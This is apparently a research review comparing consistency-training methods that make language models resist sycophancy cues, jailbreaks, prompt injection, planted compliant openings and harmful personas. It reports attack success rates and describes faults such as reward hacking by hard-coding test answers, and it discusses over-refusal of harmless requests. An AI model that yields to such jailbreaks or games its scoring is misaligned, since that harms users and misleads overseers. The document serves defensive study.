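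The test shows that the answer depends on what the activation contains. Liu and Chu take this as confirmation that the distance between activations causes sensitivity to wording, but it is weaker evidence than that because the test doesn't separate the distance from the content. A later overwrite leaves fewer layers in which the two runs can differ, and an overwrite at the last position after the final layer would bring the gap to exactly 0 whatever the cause. They also describe no control with an activation from an unrelated question, which would presumably pull the output towards the unrelated answer in the same way.

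### What a copied activation brings with it

Copying an activation that makes a model answer two paraphrases the same way can also make it give the same answer to two different questions. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, illustrates patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If a researcher copies an activation from the first run into the second and the model answers "Paris", the activation was enough to produce the first prompt's answer, and the two outputs agree even though the Colosseum is in Rome.

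In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) copied activations from one prompt, the donor, to another, the recipient. Each donor prompt showed a short program, followed by a fixed instruction to write the function above. The recipient had the same instruction but no program. The researchers copied the keys and values stored for the instruction's 39 tokens from donor to recipient, then asked the model for the function in a different programming language.

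One of the four functions tested, given the invented name "thulep", subtracts a number's smallest digit from its largest. Without the copied state, no recipient wrote a correct program for any of the four. With the state copied from a single donor, recipients succeeded in 93–100% of cases, depending on the model. These figures include only donors from which the model could still write the program after the researchers blocked its attention to the example. Random noise of the same size never worked.

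The instruction was word for word the same in both prompts, yet copying its activations from one prompt to the other transferred a whole algorithm. Irpan and colleagues' experiment also copies activations at tokens that both prompts share, and by the end of a prompt, the activations at those tokens can contain much of the information from earlier tokens.

A model given copied activations doesn't always reproduce the text they came from. When Gemma 4 31B could see the example program and was asked for one in the same language, it repeated the example exactly in 39 of 40 cases. Given copied activations instead, it wrote a correct program in 32 of 40 cases, and none was identical to the example. But RWKV-7, which compresses everything it has read into a running state instead of a cache, reproduced the example exactly in 35 of 40 cases from a copied state.

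In their main experiments, Christensen and colleagues added a difference between states instead of copying a whole state. For example, to turn a request to sum a number's digits into a request to multiply them, they averaged the difference between the states of donor prompts for the two functions and added it to the recipient prompt's state. Donor and recipient prompts described each function in the same words. The researchers acknowledge the objection that this comes close to swapping one context for another, in which case the edit would provide little evidence about how the model represents a function.

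They therefore repeated the experiments with paraphrases. In one version, every donor used the same phrasing and the recipient used a different one. In another, each donor state was averaged over three phrasings, and the recipient used a fourth. The edits mostly still worked, but less often. The drop was largest when the donors used the recipient's programming language, and averaging over phrasings seemed to make the drop smaller. So the edits carried something more general than the wording, but part of their original success depended on the wording.

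The edit can also carry over features of the donor. The researchers tried to switch Gemma 4 31B to iteration (a loop) while it wrote Java. When the edit came from a Haskell donor, the model wrote a Java method that calls itself, as is common in Haskell. When they asked for iteration in words, it wrote an ordinary loop.

In a consistency experiment, the outputs may agree after copying because the copy removed an irrelevant difference between the prompts, or because it replaced one question with another. Copying activations from a prompt that contains a different question would help to distinguish these explanations. If the patched model answers that question, the copied activations carry the question as well as the manner of answering it.

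Replacing the context does no harm in Irpan and colleagues' test, because the question is the only part of the wrapped prompt worth keeping. It would do harm if the extra words mattered. For example, if someone mentioned that they were pregnant before asking about the dose of a drug, activations from the question alone would make the model answer as if they weren't pregnant.

### From copying to training

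Activation Consistency Training (ACT) removes the need for a clean twin once training is over. Irpan and colleagues fine-tune the model until the wrapped prompt itself produces activations close to the clean ones. The loss for one pair of prompts is, up to a constant factor,

L_ACT = Σ ‖h(wrapped; θ) − h(clean; θ₀)‖²

The sum runs over the layers and the final tokens that the two prompts share. θ stands for the weights being trained and θ₀ for the weights before training. If the clean activation at one layer and token is (2, 1) and the wrapped one is (5, 5), that pair adds 3² + 4² = 25 to the loss.

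The clean activations come from the initial model and stay fixed, so training can reduce the loss only by changing the activations for the wrapped prompts. If the clean activations could change too, training could reduce the loss by making the activations for all prompts alike, which would destroy the information in them.

Irpan and colleagues first tried training on all positions. That failed, so they computed the loss only on the final tokens that the clean and cued prompts share. This restriction makes sense because the cue's tokens have no counterpart in the clean prompt, and so no obvious target.

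Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT) uses the same pairs of prompts but compares words instead of activations. The initial model first answers the clean prompt. Training then raises the probability of that answer y, token by token, after the wrapped prompt:

L_BCT = −Σ log p(yᵢ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens of y; θ)

If the clean answer is the single token "4" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2 after the wrapped prompt, the BCT loss is 1.61. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. This loss depends only on the probability of the answer and not on how the model computes it, whereas ACT trains the model's activations without using the answer.

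*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced BCT, the older method, to stop GPT-3.5-Turbo from reasoning toward whatever answer a cue suggested. Training on one kind of cue reduced biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks, but by an average of only 37% on kinds of cue not in the training data. Neither BCT nor ACT requires correct answers, since the model supplies its own targets.

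### Sycophancy: about equal

Irpan and colleagues compared the two methods on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They built the training pairs from three question sets by adding a statement that the user prefers a particular wrong answer. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with and without a suggested answer. They trained only the weights of the attention blocks, and for each method they report the best of several runs.

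The table shows how often each model avoided the suggested answer, in percent. The last column is an estimate of the score if the cue had no effect, calculated from accuracy without a cue in the same way as the 87% above.

| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT | If the cue had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 87 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 92 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 89 |
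| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 97 |

ACT improved results by 10.3 points on average and BCT by 9.8, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT's gain was within the margin of error and BCT was clearly better. Both methods left at least 45% of the cue's effect in place on every model, by the estimate in the last column. On Gemma 2 2B, ACT in all layers did about as well as patching layer 20 alone.

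In Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy results, the ACT version scored lower on MMLU than the BCT version on three of the five models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 87.8% with ACT and to 89.1% with BCT. These results don't support the paper's claim that ACT tended to have smaller side effects on MMLU accuracy.

The comparison with older training data is clearer. When the researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they call stale data, its MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic. Using the model's own answers to clean prompts avoids this problem, and those answers also reflect any later change in how developers want the model to behave.

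Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), another common method, trains the model to prefer its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the prompt with the cue. On Gemma 2 2B, DPO reached 72.0% and beat both consistency methods, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse, at 73.0%.

### Jailbreaks: a trade between two kinds of error

For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is a plainly harmful request, and the wrapped prompt hides it in, for example, a role-play or a long list of harmless requests. The researchers kept only the pairs where the model refused the clean prompt but complied with the wrapped one, leaving 830 to 1,330 per model.

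They measured how often jailbreaks succeeded on two sets of harmful prompts, ClearHarm and WildguardTest. They also measured how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful, again on two sets. These are the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
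| ACT and BCT together | 6.6% | 75.7% |
| DPO | 5.8% | 73.8% |
| Answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.6% | 85.1% |

BCT stopped nine tenths of the jailbreaks that had worked before, and ACT stopped a third. But BCT also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. Wrong refusals would be rarer in ordinary use, because few ordinary requests look harmful. The rate is also partly due to the choice of run, since other BCT settings produced fewer wrong refusals but stopped fewer jailbreaks. Every answer that BCT trained the model to copy in this experiment was a refusal, and the researchers expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would help.

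Training on stale data, in this case refusals from the previous Gemini model, worked surprisingly well. About twice as many jailbreaks succeeded as with BCT, but the model answered noticeably more of the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues suggest that the previous model may not have been old enough for its data to hurt performance, and they call their evidence on the benefits of fresh data mixed.

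ACT's results also varied widely between models. This table shows the success rate of jailbreaks on ClearHarm:

| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

On Gemma 2 27B, ACT stopped most of the jailbreaks, and the model answered slightly more harmless requests than before. That would be the better tradeoff for many uses. On the newer models, most jailbreaks still worked after ACT.

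The figures for harmless requests are less certain than those for jailbreaks. The two sets of harmless requests contain only 86 and 105 prompts, so ACT's apparent negative effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash amounts to about ten prompts and may be due to chance. A model also graded the responses. When the researchers checked a sample of difficult cases by hand, they agreed with its grades 91% of the time for harmful answers but only 79% of the time for wrong refusals.

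Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT teaches a model to recognise unsafe prompts with few false alarms but many misses. The position of the cue may also matter. In the sycophancy example the cue comes first, so the shared ending includes the whole question. Some jailbreaks add text after the request, such as a reminder to stay in character. The shared ending then excludes the request and may consist of little more than the marker that closes the user's turn, which leaves ACT fewer positions at which to match activations. Nobody seems to have tested whether position matters. A simple first step would be to sort the jailbreaks by where the added text falls.

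### Two different changes to the model

ACT and BCT did about equally well on sycophancy, so they might have changed the model in the same way. To check, Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while they trained Gemma 3 4B. If the methods were equivalent, training with either one should also have reduced the other's loss.

BCT moved the activations on clean and wrapped prompts further apart, even though it made the model less sycophantic. ACT brought the activations closer together but hardly raised the probability of the exact clean answer.

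The result for BCT also counts against Liu and Chu's view that the distance between activations is the main driver of sensitivity, because the distance grew while the answers became steadier. Their formula allows for this, since the extra distance may lie in directions that don't affect the answer, like (4, −3) in the example above, or the gradient may have shrunk. Distance alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a method has worked. CoIN is further evidence of this, because it made activations match without making answers much steadier.

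The two methods also led to different kinds of refusal in the examples Irpan and colleagues looked at. One jailbreak told Gemini 2.5 Flash to play a boastful expert who never declines a question. After BCT, the model refused outright. After ACT, it stayed in character but gave no usable instructions. Refusals after ACT also generally explained more. The researchers suggest that BCT makes responses more uniform because it trains on specific words. The examples are hand-picked, so we can't tell from them how common either style is.

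Training with BCT and ACT together gave almost the same result as BCT alone. The combined training used a small weight for ACT, which had worked best when ACT was used by itself, so BCT may have outweighed it. A better balance might still combine BCT's protection with ACT's lower rate of wrong refusals, but no result shows this yet.

Irpan and colleagues also tested whether ACT needs to change the whole model. When they trained only the second half of the layers in Gemma 2 2B, the model avoided the user's answer 60.0% of the time, compared with 64.0% when they trained all layers. Its MMLU accuracy was slightly higher, at 60.0% compared with 58.6%. They infer that the causes of sycophancy are not confined to the later layers. Training the earlier layers too seems to reduce sycophancy, though this is one comparison on the smallest model.

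They had expected ACT either to be too hard to train or to work much better than BCT, but neither happened. They recommend BCT, which is also simpler because it needs no access to activations. The next section covers later work that tries activation matching on other failures, including *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026).

### What both methods take for granted

ACT and BCT use the model's behaviour on the clean prompt as the standard, which means it must already be good. If the model complies with a plainly worded harmful request, both methods will teach it to comply under every wrapper too. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by removing such cases from the jailbreak data. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as good behaviour, and also has to choose the cues.

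The other danger is that the model learns to ignore too much. Irpan and colleagues found little sign of this, but they say that their tests were not exhaustive and that training may have made the models less attentive to detail.

The user in the sycophancy training prompts always prefers a wrong answer, so a model could do well by learning to distrust anything the user suggests. Testing the same models with correct suggestions would show whether they had learned to ignore the user's opinion or to avoid whichever answer the user prefers. It would also help to test them with added facts that ought to change the answer.

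## Activation matching tried on other failures and on reasoning models

Irpan and colleagues matched only the residual stream and tested only sycophancy and jailbreaks. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, published by Gautam, Shah and colleagues in June 2026, tries two other targets for matching and four other kinds of failure. A month earlier, another team applied ACT to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In both studies, matching activations works much better than BCT in some cases. In others from the June study, matching does nothing or makes the model worse.

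### Matching MLP states and attention patterns

MLP Consistency Training (MLPCT) compares vectors inside the MLP. An MLP first expands its input x into a longer vector h, then compresses that vector back to the size of the residual stream. In the models tested,

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x

where SiLU is a smooth function that brings most negative numbers close to 0, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The loss is the cosine distance, 1 − cos(h_wrapped, h_clean), averaged over all layers and shared tokens. It ignores length. If the clean vector is (1, 2), a wrapped vector of (2, 4) costs nothing, while (2, −1), at a right angle, costs 1.

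Attention Consistency Training (AttCT) treats each attention head's weights at a token as a probability distribution and penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the clean and wrapped distributions. This divergence is the square of the distance that Manev used. If a head gives 0.8 of its weight to the question and 0.2 to the instructions, and a cue then takes 0.4 away from the question, the divergence is 0.25 bits.

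Both methods train only small adapters in the attention blocks. The MLP weights stay frozen, so even MLPCT has to work by changing what attention passes to the MLP.

The results depend heavily on training settings. On Gemma 3 4B, MLPCT cut a measure of sycophancy from 0.532 to 0.070 with cosine distance, but only to 0.358 with the squared distance between vectors scaled to length 1. For such vectors, the squared distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so the gap probably comes from the scale of the loss rather than the kind of distance.

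### Sycophancy and jailbreaks again

The sycophancy measure is how often a model picks the suggested wrong option with the cue, minus how often it picks that option without the cue. The table shows averages over five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The last column comes from a separate test with questions on subjects such as politics and philosophy. A score of 50% on that test would mean no sycophancy.

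| Training | Cue effect left, held-out questions | Cue effect left, MMLU | Sycophantic answers, separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| BCT | 78% | 95% | 78% |
| ACT | 4% | 3% | 80% |
| MLPCT | 19% | 10% | 84% |
| AttCT | 2% | 9% | 84% |

The three internal methods almost removed the effect of the cue and barely changed MMLU accuracy. Most of the sycophancy remained on the separate test. BCT's 78% on that test comes almost entirely from Gemma 3 27B, which fell from 92% to 46%. The other four models improved by 1 to 5 points.

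These results don't match those of Irpan and colleagues, who found that ACT and BCT worked about equally well and that neither came close to removing the effect completely. Here, on Gemma 3 27B and MMLU questions, ACT removed the whole effect and BCT removed less than a tenth of it. BCT's learning rate may have been too low. The sycophancy sweeps for MLPCT and AttCT used a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is very low for adapters, and BCT's run may have used the same rate. In the persona experiment below, where the peak rate was 2 × 10⁻⁴, the model learned readily from BCT.

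BCT did no better on jailbreaks. On Gemma 3 27B the success rate on ClearHarm went from 49% to 51%, whereas BCT had stopped most such jailbreaks on that model for Irpan and colleagues. AttCT halved the success rate to 24%. But AttCT also raised the rate on Qwen3-4B, which had refused nearly everything, from 6% to 27%. (The paper lists average jailbreak results for ACT, but a note to its per-model results says the team never ran that test.)

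The team tested on three other models whether the text added in a jailbreak works by drawing attention away from the request, which would explain why AttCT seems to make sense for jailbreaks. The added text did draw attention away, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. The amount of diverted attention is therefore a poor guide to what AttCT changes to stop jailbreaks.

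### Personas, planted openings and repeated rejection

In the persona test, the prompt lists harmless facts about a person, such as their birthplace and diet, and then asks the model for its name and for answers to two moral questions. With enough facts, the model starts to answer as that person. A judge model scores the moral answers from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. These are the averages for 24 harmful and 20 harmless figures, with 32 facts in the prompt:

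| Training | Adopts harmful persona | Safety score | Adopts harmless persona | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| MLPCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |
| AttCT | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |

The main text names the model as Gemma 3 27B, but the appendix with these results names Gemma 2 27B.

MLPCT stopped the model from adopting any persona but lowered the safety score for harmless figures from 90 to 60. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the model could no longer use biographical context constructively. That may be right, though two moral questions are a weak test of it. Every harmless figure scored exactly 60 and every harmful one exactly 100, so the answers probably no longer depended on the individual. BCT also stopped the model from adopting harmless personas, which would be a drawback for a student who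 wants to interview a simulated Marie Curie.

The perfect scores for BCT are less impressive than they look, because the training questions came from a pool of 19 that included all four test questions. The model may have learned fixed answers to those four. The result does carry over to 43 other people, since all the training pairs used facts about Hitler.

Another test puts the added text after the prompt. An attacker who can write the opening of the model's answer can word it as if the model had agreed to a harmful request, and the model tends to continue from there. This opening cannot change any activation in the prompt, since tokens don't attend to later ones. The clean and wrapped activations over the prompt are therefore identical, so the matching loss is 0 before training begins.

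The measure is how often the model complies with the planted opening minus how often it complies without it:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 36% |
| ACT | 50% | 80% |
| AttCT | 46% | 36% |
| BCT | 0% | 0% |

Training changes nothing when the loss is 0, so ACT's 80% on Gemma must come from something else in the set-up, which the paper doesn't explain. MLPCT also scores 0% in the paper's summary, but only because the team added the BCT loss to it. The team also combined BCT with ordinary training on examples of refusals. The measure is a difference, so a model that complied with every request would also score 0%.

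Activation matching failed most clearly in a test of repeated rejection. The user rejects every answer from Gemma 3 27B for 20 turns, each time with a neutral remark that gives no reason. The model's replies come to resemble distress, and a judge model scores each one from 0 to 10 for frustration. The control is ordinary fine-tuning on general instructions.

| Training | Scores of 5 or more at turn 20, open-ended requests | Same, puzzles | Average score, puzzles |
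|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 89.3% | 4.50 |
| Control | 78.4% | 46.7% | 3.20 |
| BCT | 0% | 0% | 0.54 |
| ACT | 89.6% | 86.7% | 5.31 |
| AttCT | 84.8% | 90.7% | 6.11 |
| MLPCT | 88.8% | 94.7% | 5.87 |

All three internal methods raised the average score. On open-ended requests, some of the harm may come from fine-tuning itself, since the control also made the model worse there. The team also gave the model a command to delete itself, which the untrained model used in 42% of conversations about open-ended requests and 47% of those about puzzles. According to the paper's text, the internal methods matched or exceeded these rates, but the paper's own figures are mostly lower, at 32–45% for open-ended requests and 36–43% for puzzles. BCT lowered the rates to 2% and 0%, respectively.

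The matched text, typically about 600 tokens, covered the question, the model's latest answer and the user's rejection. The clean prompt contained only the question, so most of those tokens had no clean activation to match. BCT's task was much easier because its target was a calm answer to the original question, which another model had sometimes rewritten to suit the tone of the conversation.

The fourth new failure occurs in models fine-tuned on harmful data that misbehave mainly when given a particular system prompt. With that prompt, 29–40% of answers were misaligned, and BCT reduced this to nearly 0 with at most 200 examples per model. The team did not try any internal method on this failure.

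### Does a clean counterpart predict success?

Gautam and colleagues draw a practical rule from these results. Internal matching suits a disturbance for which every wrapped token position has a clean counterpart, and BCT suits failures that develop over the course of a response. The rule explains the planted openings and the repeated rejections. It has more trouble with transfer, which the team measured by training Gemma 3 27B on one failure and testing it on others:

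| Trained on | Cue effect left | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Frustration, puzzles | Extra compliance with a planted opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy (MLPCT) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Rejection (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.87 (disputed) | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The last column uses different prompts from the earlier test, so the untrained model scores 0.52 here instead of 36%.

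MLPCT gets no training signal from planted openings, yet training with it on sycophancy reduced their effect from 0.52 to 0.34. This doesn't contradict the rule if the rule is only about which examples give a training signal. The trained adapters act on every token, including those in the answer. In that case, a missing counterpart only shows that a method can't train on a failure, and the model may still improve on that failure after training on something else.

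It is also doubtful that sycophancy and planted openings have anything special in common. All three trained models in the table resist planted openings better than the original model, and BCT on jailbreaks reached the same 0.34. Almost any fine-tuning might have this effect, and the comparison has no control to rule that out.

BCT on jailbreaks raises a similar problem. It more than halved the cue effect and nearly removed the frustration, but it didn't reduce jailbreaks at all. The paper suggests that training can teach a steadier refusal that carries over to other kinds of pressure, which is hard to accept here because the model didn't refuse jailbreaks any more steadily.

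The disputed figure matters because it is the paper's main example of harmful transfer. According to the main text, training on rejection raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 0.49 to 0.87 because the model learned to stay calm and keep helping. The appendix gives the same two numbers, for the same model and training, as the rate of refusals, which would make the transfer beneficial. The paper doesn't include enough information to tell which description is correct.

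Other results are better evidence of harm. Training with MLPCT on sycophancy raised the frustration score from 4.50 to 5.91. Training with BCT on rejection made the model safer than the original when persona facts came before the question (62.5 against 52.6) but much less safe when the same facts came after it (48.0 against 77.8). The internal methods hardly changed the safety score when the facts came after the question.

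### Six shared tokens in reasoning models

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, matched far fewer positions. Their jailbreaks completely reword a harmful request, so the only ending the clean and wrapped prompts share is the about six tokens that the chat format adds. These tokens close the user's turn, open the assistant's turn and, in reasoning models, start the thinking. BCT, in contrast, has to train on the whole reasoning trace and the answer, which can run to thousands of tokens.

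ACT worked very well, which suggests that not every wrapped position needs a clean counterpart. The team trained five models on about 100 pairs each, plus 100 harmless prompts on which the model should stay unchanged. They then tested the models against fixed jailbreaks and against a second language model, which they trained by reinforcement learning to attack each defended model separately. The attacker had 40 attempts at each harmful request and needed to succeed only once.

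| Model | Fixed jailbreaks, ACT | Fixed jailbreaks, BCT | Trained attacker, ACT | Trained attacker, BCT | MMLU change, ACT | MMLU change, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.4% | 51.0% | 14% | 36% | −3.5 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 18.4% | 0% | 30% | −5.3 | −1.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 15% | −5.8 | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.5% | 0% | 1% | 1% | −7.9 | −2.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.2% | 14.3% | 33% | 57% | −2.7 | −0.4 |

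Without training, the fixed jailbreaks succeeded 12–74% of the time and the trained attacker 88–100%. A shortage of shared tokens is therefore unlikely to be the main reason ACT did poorly against jailbreaks in the Gemini and Gemma 3 models that Irpan and colleagues tested. The copying experiments showed that the last tokens of a prompt can carry much of the information from earlier tokens.

ACT lowered MMLU scores by about 5 points on average, compared with 1.7 for BCT. Some of that drop may be due to unfinished reasoning, since an answer counted as wrong if the reasoning ran past the token limit. MMLU also doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful. Such refusals were BCT's main drawback in the earlier jailbreak experiments, but Shah and colleagues don't report them for the trained models. They also tuned ACT's adapter settings for each model but used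 one recipe for BCT, so part of ACT's lead may be due to tuning.

### A ranking that reverses

The same team tested both methods against prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in the text that a model has been asked to process. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the better method depends on the test:

| GPT-OSS-20B | No training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that succeeded, OPI | 41.3% | 29.6% | 4.4% |
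| Fixed attacks that succeeded, AlpacaFarm | 80.3% | 39.3% | 27.6% |
| Fixed attacks that succeeded, SEP | 73.2% | 21.7% | 14.7% |
| Trained attacker succeeded at least once in 8 tries | 100% | 37.0% | 57.4% |
| Model did the user's task and resisted at least once in 8 tries | 39.8% | 39.8% | 68.5% |
| MMLU accuracy | 83.1% | 74.9% | 72.4% |

BCT is better on all three sets of fixed attacks, and ACT is better against the trained attacker. In 108 test cases, the 95% intervals for that attacker's success rate were 28–46% against ACT and 48–66% against BCT. These don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. But the model trained with BCT completed the user's own task far more often under attack, so BCT might still be the better choice for someone who cares more about getting the work done than about preventing hijacking.

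The trained attacker's 37.0% success rate on AlpacaFarm probably understates how vulnerable ACT is. The fixed attacks succeeded against ACT 39.3% of the time on the same dataset with a single try. An attacker with eight tries should at least match that by reusing the best fixed attack, so the trained attacker had not found the most effective attack.

On other models, results on fixed attacks were even worse at predicting how well a method would resist the trained attacker. On Qwen3-8B, ACT let through only 0.7% of the fixed AlpacaFarm attacks, but the trained attacker succeeded in 59.3% of cases against ACT and 94.4% against BCT. On Gemma-4-E4B, both methods stopped at least about 97% of the fixed attacks, but the trained attacker succeeded nearly every time. On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT resisted the trained attacker somewhat better than ACT, but accuracy on tasks without an attack fell from 69.6%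 to 6.7%.

Shah and colleagues also tested their jailbreak-trained models by replacing their reasoning with reasoning that had led the untrained model to comply. With ACT, all five models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the BCT models complied. On Qwen3-8B, the ACT model refused all 82 requests even when its answer already began with a sentence agreeing to comply.

This is stronger evidence than the MLPCT result that training on the prompt can protect against text that comes after it. However, the disguised request is still in the prompt, so training can set the model to refuse before the misleading reasoning begins. Twenty rejections in a row contain no such request, but the format tokens that open the next answer do have a clean counterpart. Neither team tried the obvious experiment of matching only those tokens instead of 600.

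### Do the methods learn one correction?

ACT, MLPCT and AttCT may teach a model the same thing. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* examines this in Gemma 3 4B after training on sycophancy. For each method, the team subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's on the same prompts, then averaged the differences to get a direction that summarises what training changed, much like a steering vector.

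The directions for the three internal methods were similar, with a mean cosine similarity in layer 13 of about 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the MLP output. BCT's direction was unrelated to them in that layer and pointed partly the opposite way in layer 28. The direction for ordinary fine-tuning had little similarity to any of them. Training with one internal method also lowered the losses of the other two. Combining two of them rarely worked better than using the better one alone, as one would expect if both teach the same correction.

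The comparison with BCT has a serious weakness, because BCT had not worked on this model. The cue effect on MMLU was 0.520 before training and 0.524 after. If the team analysed the same trained model, the BCT direction may differ from the others because the training did not correct sycophancy, rather than because BCT corrects it in another way.

Two further experiments provide weaker evidence than they seem to. In one, the team added a method's direction at an early layer and then subtracted the resulting change from the residual stream at a later layer, which removed the effect for all four methods. This result was almost guaranteed, because later layers receive information from earlier ones only through the residual stream. In the other, copying one activation from the ACT model into the original model at layer 26 recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on prompts where only the ACT model was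 right, but by that depth the activation may largely encode the chosen answer.

Shah and colleagues found a direction for ACT on jailbreaks in the same way, and tested it by steering. On Qwen3-8B, adding it to the untrained model at strength 10 raised refusals of jailbreaks to 100%, and subtracting it from the ACT model cut them to 1.2%. But at strength 10 the untrained model also refused 21% of harmless requests. At strength 5 it made no such false refusals, but refused only 61% of jailbreaks. On Qwen3-1.7B, adding and subtracting the direction had equally clear effects, with 56% false refusals. On the other three models, the effect was partial or came with broken output.

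There is fair evidence that different internal methods learn a similar, roughly linear correction for one failure, and that ACT's correction for another failure is roughly linear in two models. Neither result explains transfer between failures. That explanation would require the correction for sycophancy to resemble the one needed for another failure, such as planted openings, and nobody has compared them. BCT also produced the largest beneficial transfers in the Gemma 3 27B experiments, even though its direction lies outside the shared group. A direct test would be to subtract the correction learned by the sycophancy-trained MLPCT model while it answers prompts with planted openings, and see whether the protection disappears.

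## When consistency training strengthens a fault or hides it

ACT and BCT take their training targets from the model itself, so they might strengthen a fault the model already has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Both methods sharply reduced two of the faults, but ACT made sycophancy worse. It had reduced sycophancy in the earlier studies. Another team found that BCT can hide a fault, because after training, models mentioned a cue less often even when it had changed their answer.

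### Four faults and seven methods

Africa and Mani started with seven open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and fine-tuned each to have one of four faults:

- **Reward hacking:** the model games the way a task is scored, for example by hard-coding the answers to a program's tests.
- **Emergent misalignment:** after training on risky financial advice, the model gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects.
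- **Spurious correlation:** the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions "ambiance".
- **Sycophancy:** the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a greatest common divisor problem. It learned this from about 20 examples, in all of which the user was right.

They repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds for each of the five smaller models and one seed for each of the two 70B models, which gave (5 × 5 + 2) × 4 = 108 faulty models. They then measured how common the fault was before and after consistency training.

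Five of the seven methods generate labels. The faulty model answers new prompts, the method selects or alters the answers, and ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on the result.

| Method | How it produces a training answer |
|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | Samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability |
| Diverse-Decoding | Produces answers with three decoding rules, and a separate ranking model picks one |
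| Multi-View Consistency | Keeps a plain answer only if it agrees with a step-by-step answer or one in a structured format |
| Self-Refinement | Writes a draft, then an improved version |
| Self-Rewarding | Writes one answer, scores it from 0 to 5 and puts the score in front |

The other two methods are ACT and BCT. The paper gives a total of 602 runs, including 80 for ACT and BCT together. Its results tables list 80 runs for each, so the total was probably 682.

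### What happened with ACT

The results varied so much between runs that the main measure is sign consistency, the share of runs in which the fault became less common. A method with no systematic effect should score about 50%. The measure ignores the size of each change. If five runs changed the rate of a fault by −30, 0, +1, +1 and +2 points, sign consistency would be only 20%, although the rate fell by 5.2 points on average.

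A run with no change also counts the same as a run that got worse. This matters for sycophancy because the average rate before consistency training was 77.6%, and some models were probably too close to 100% to rise much. In another experiment, an external reward model chose the training answers, and sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs. The paper calls this 90% amplification, but sycophancy rose by 1.5 points on average, and some of the other 18 runs may not have changed.

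The table gives the average changes for ACT and BCT in percentage points. The starting rates are averages over the faulty models in general, not only those used for these two methods.

| Fault | Rate before | Change with ACT | ACT runs that improved | Change with BCT | BCT runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −55.2 | 20 of 20 | −48.5 | 19 of 20 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −17.2 | 19 of 20 | −17.5 | 19 of 20 |
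| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | +9.5 | 6 of 20 | −13.2 | 14 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +18.8 | 2 of 20 | +10.0 | 7 of 20 |

The split between better and worse runs is statistically significant for both methods on the first two faults, and for ACT on sycophancy. The other three splits could be due to chance.

These effects look very large, possibly because ACT and BCT badly damaged the models. Accuracy on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, averaged 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the label-generating methods. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the averages were 5% and 1.5%, which is far below guessing and suggests that many responses contained no usable answer. Africa and Mani describe this as trading capability for safety.

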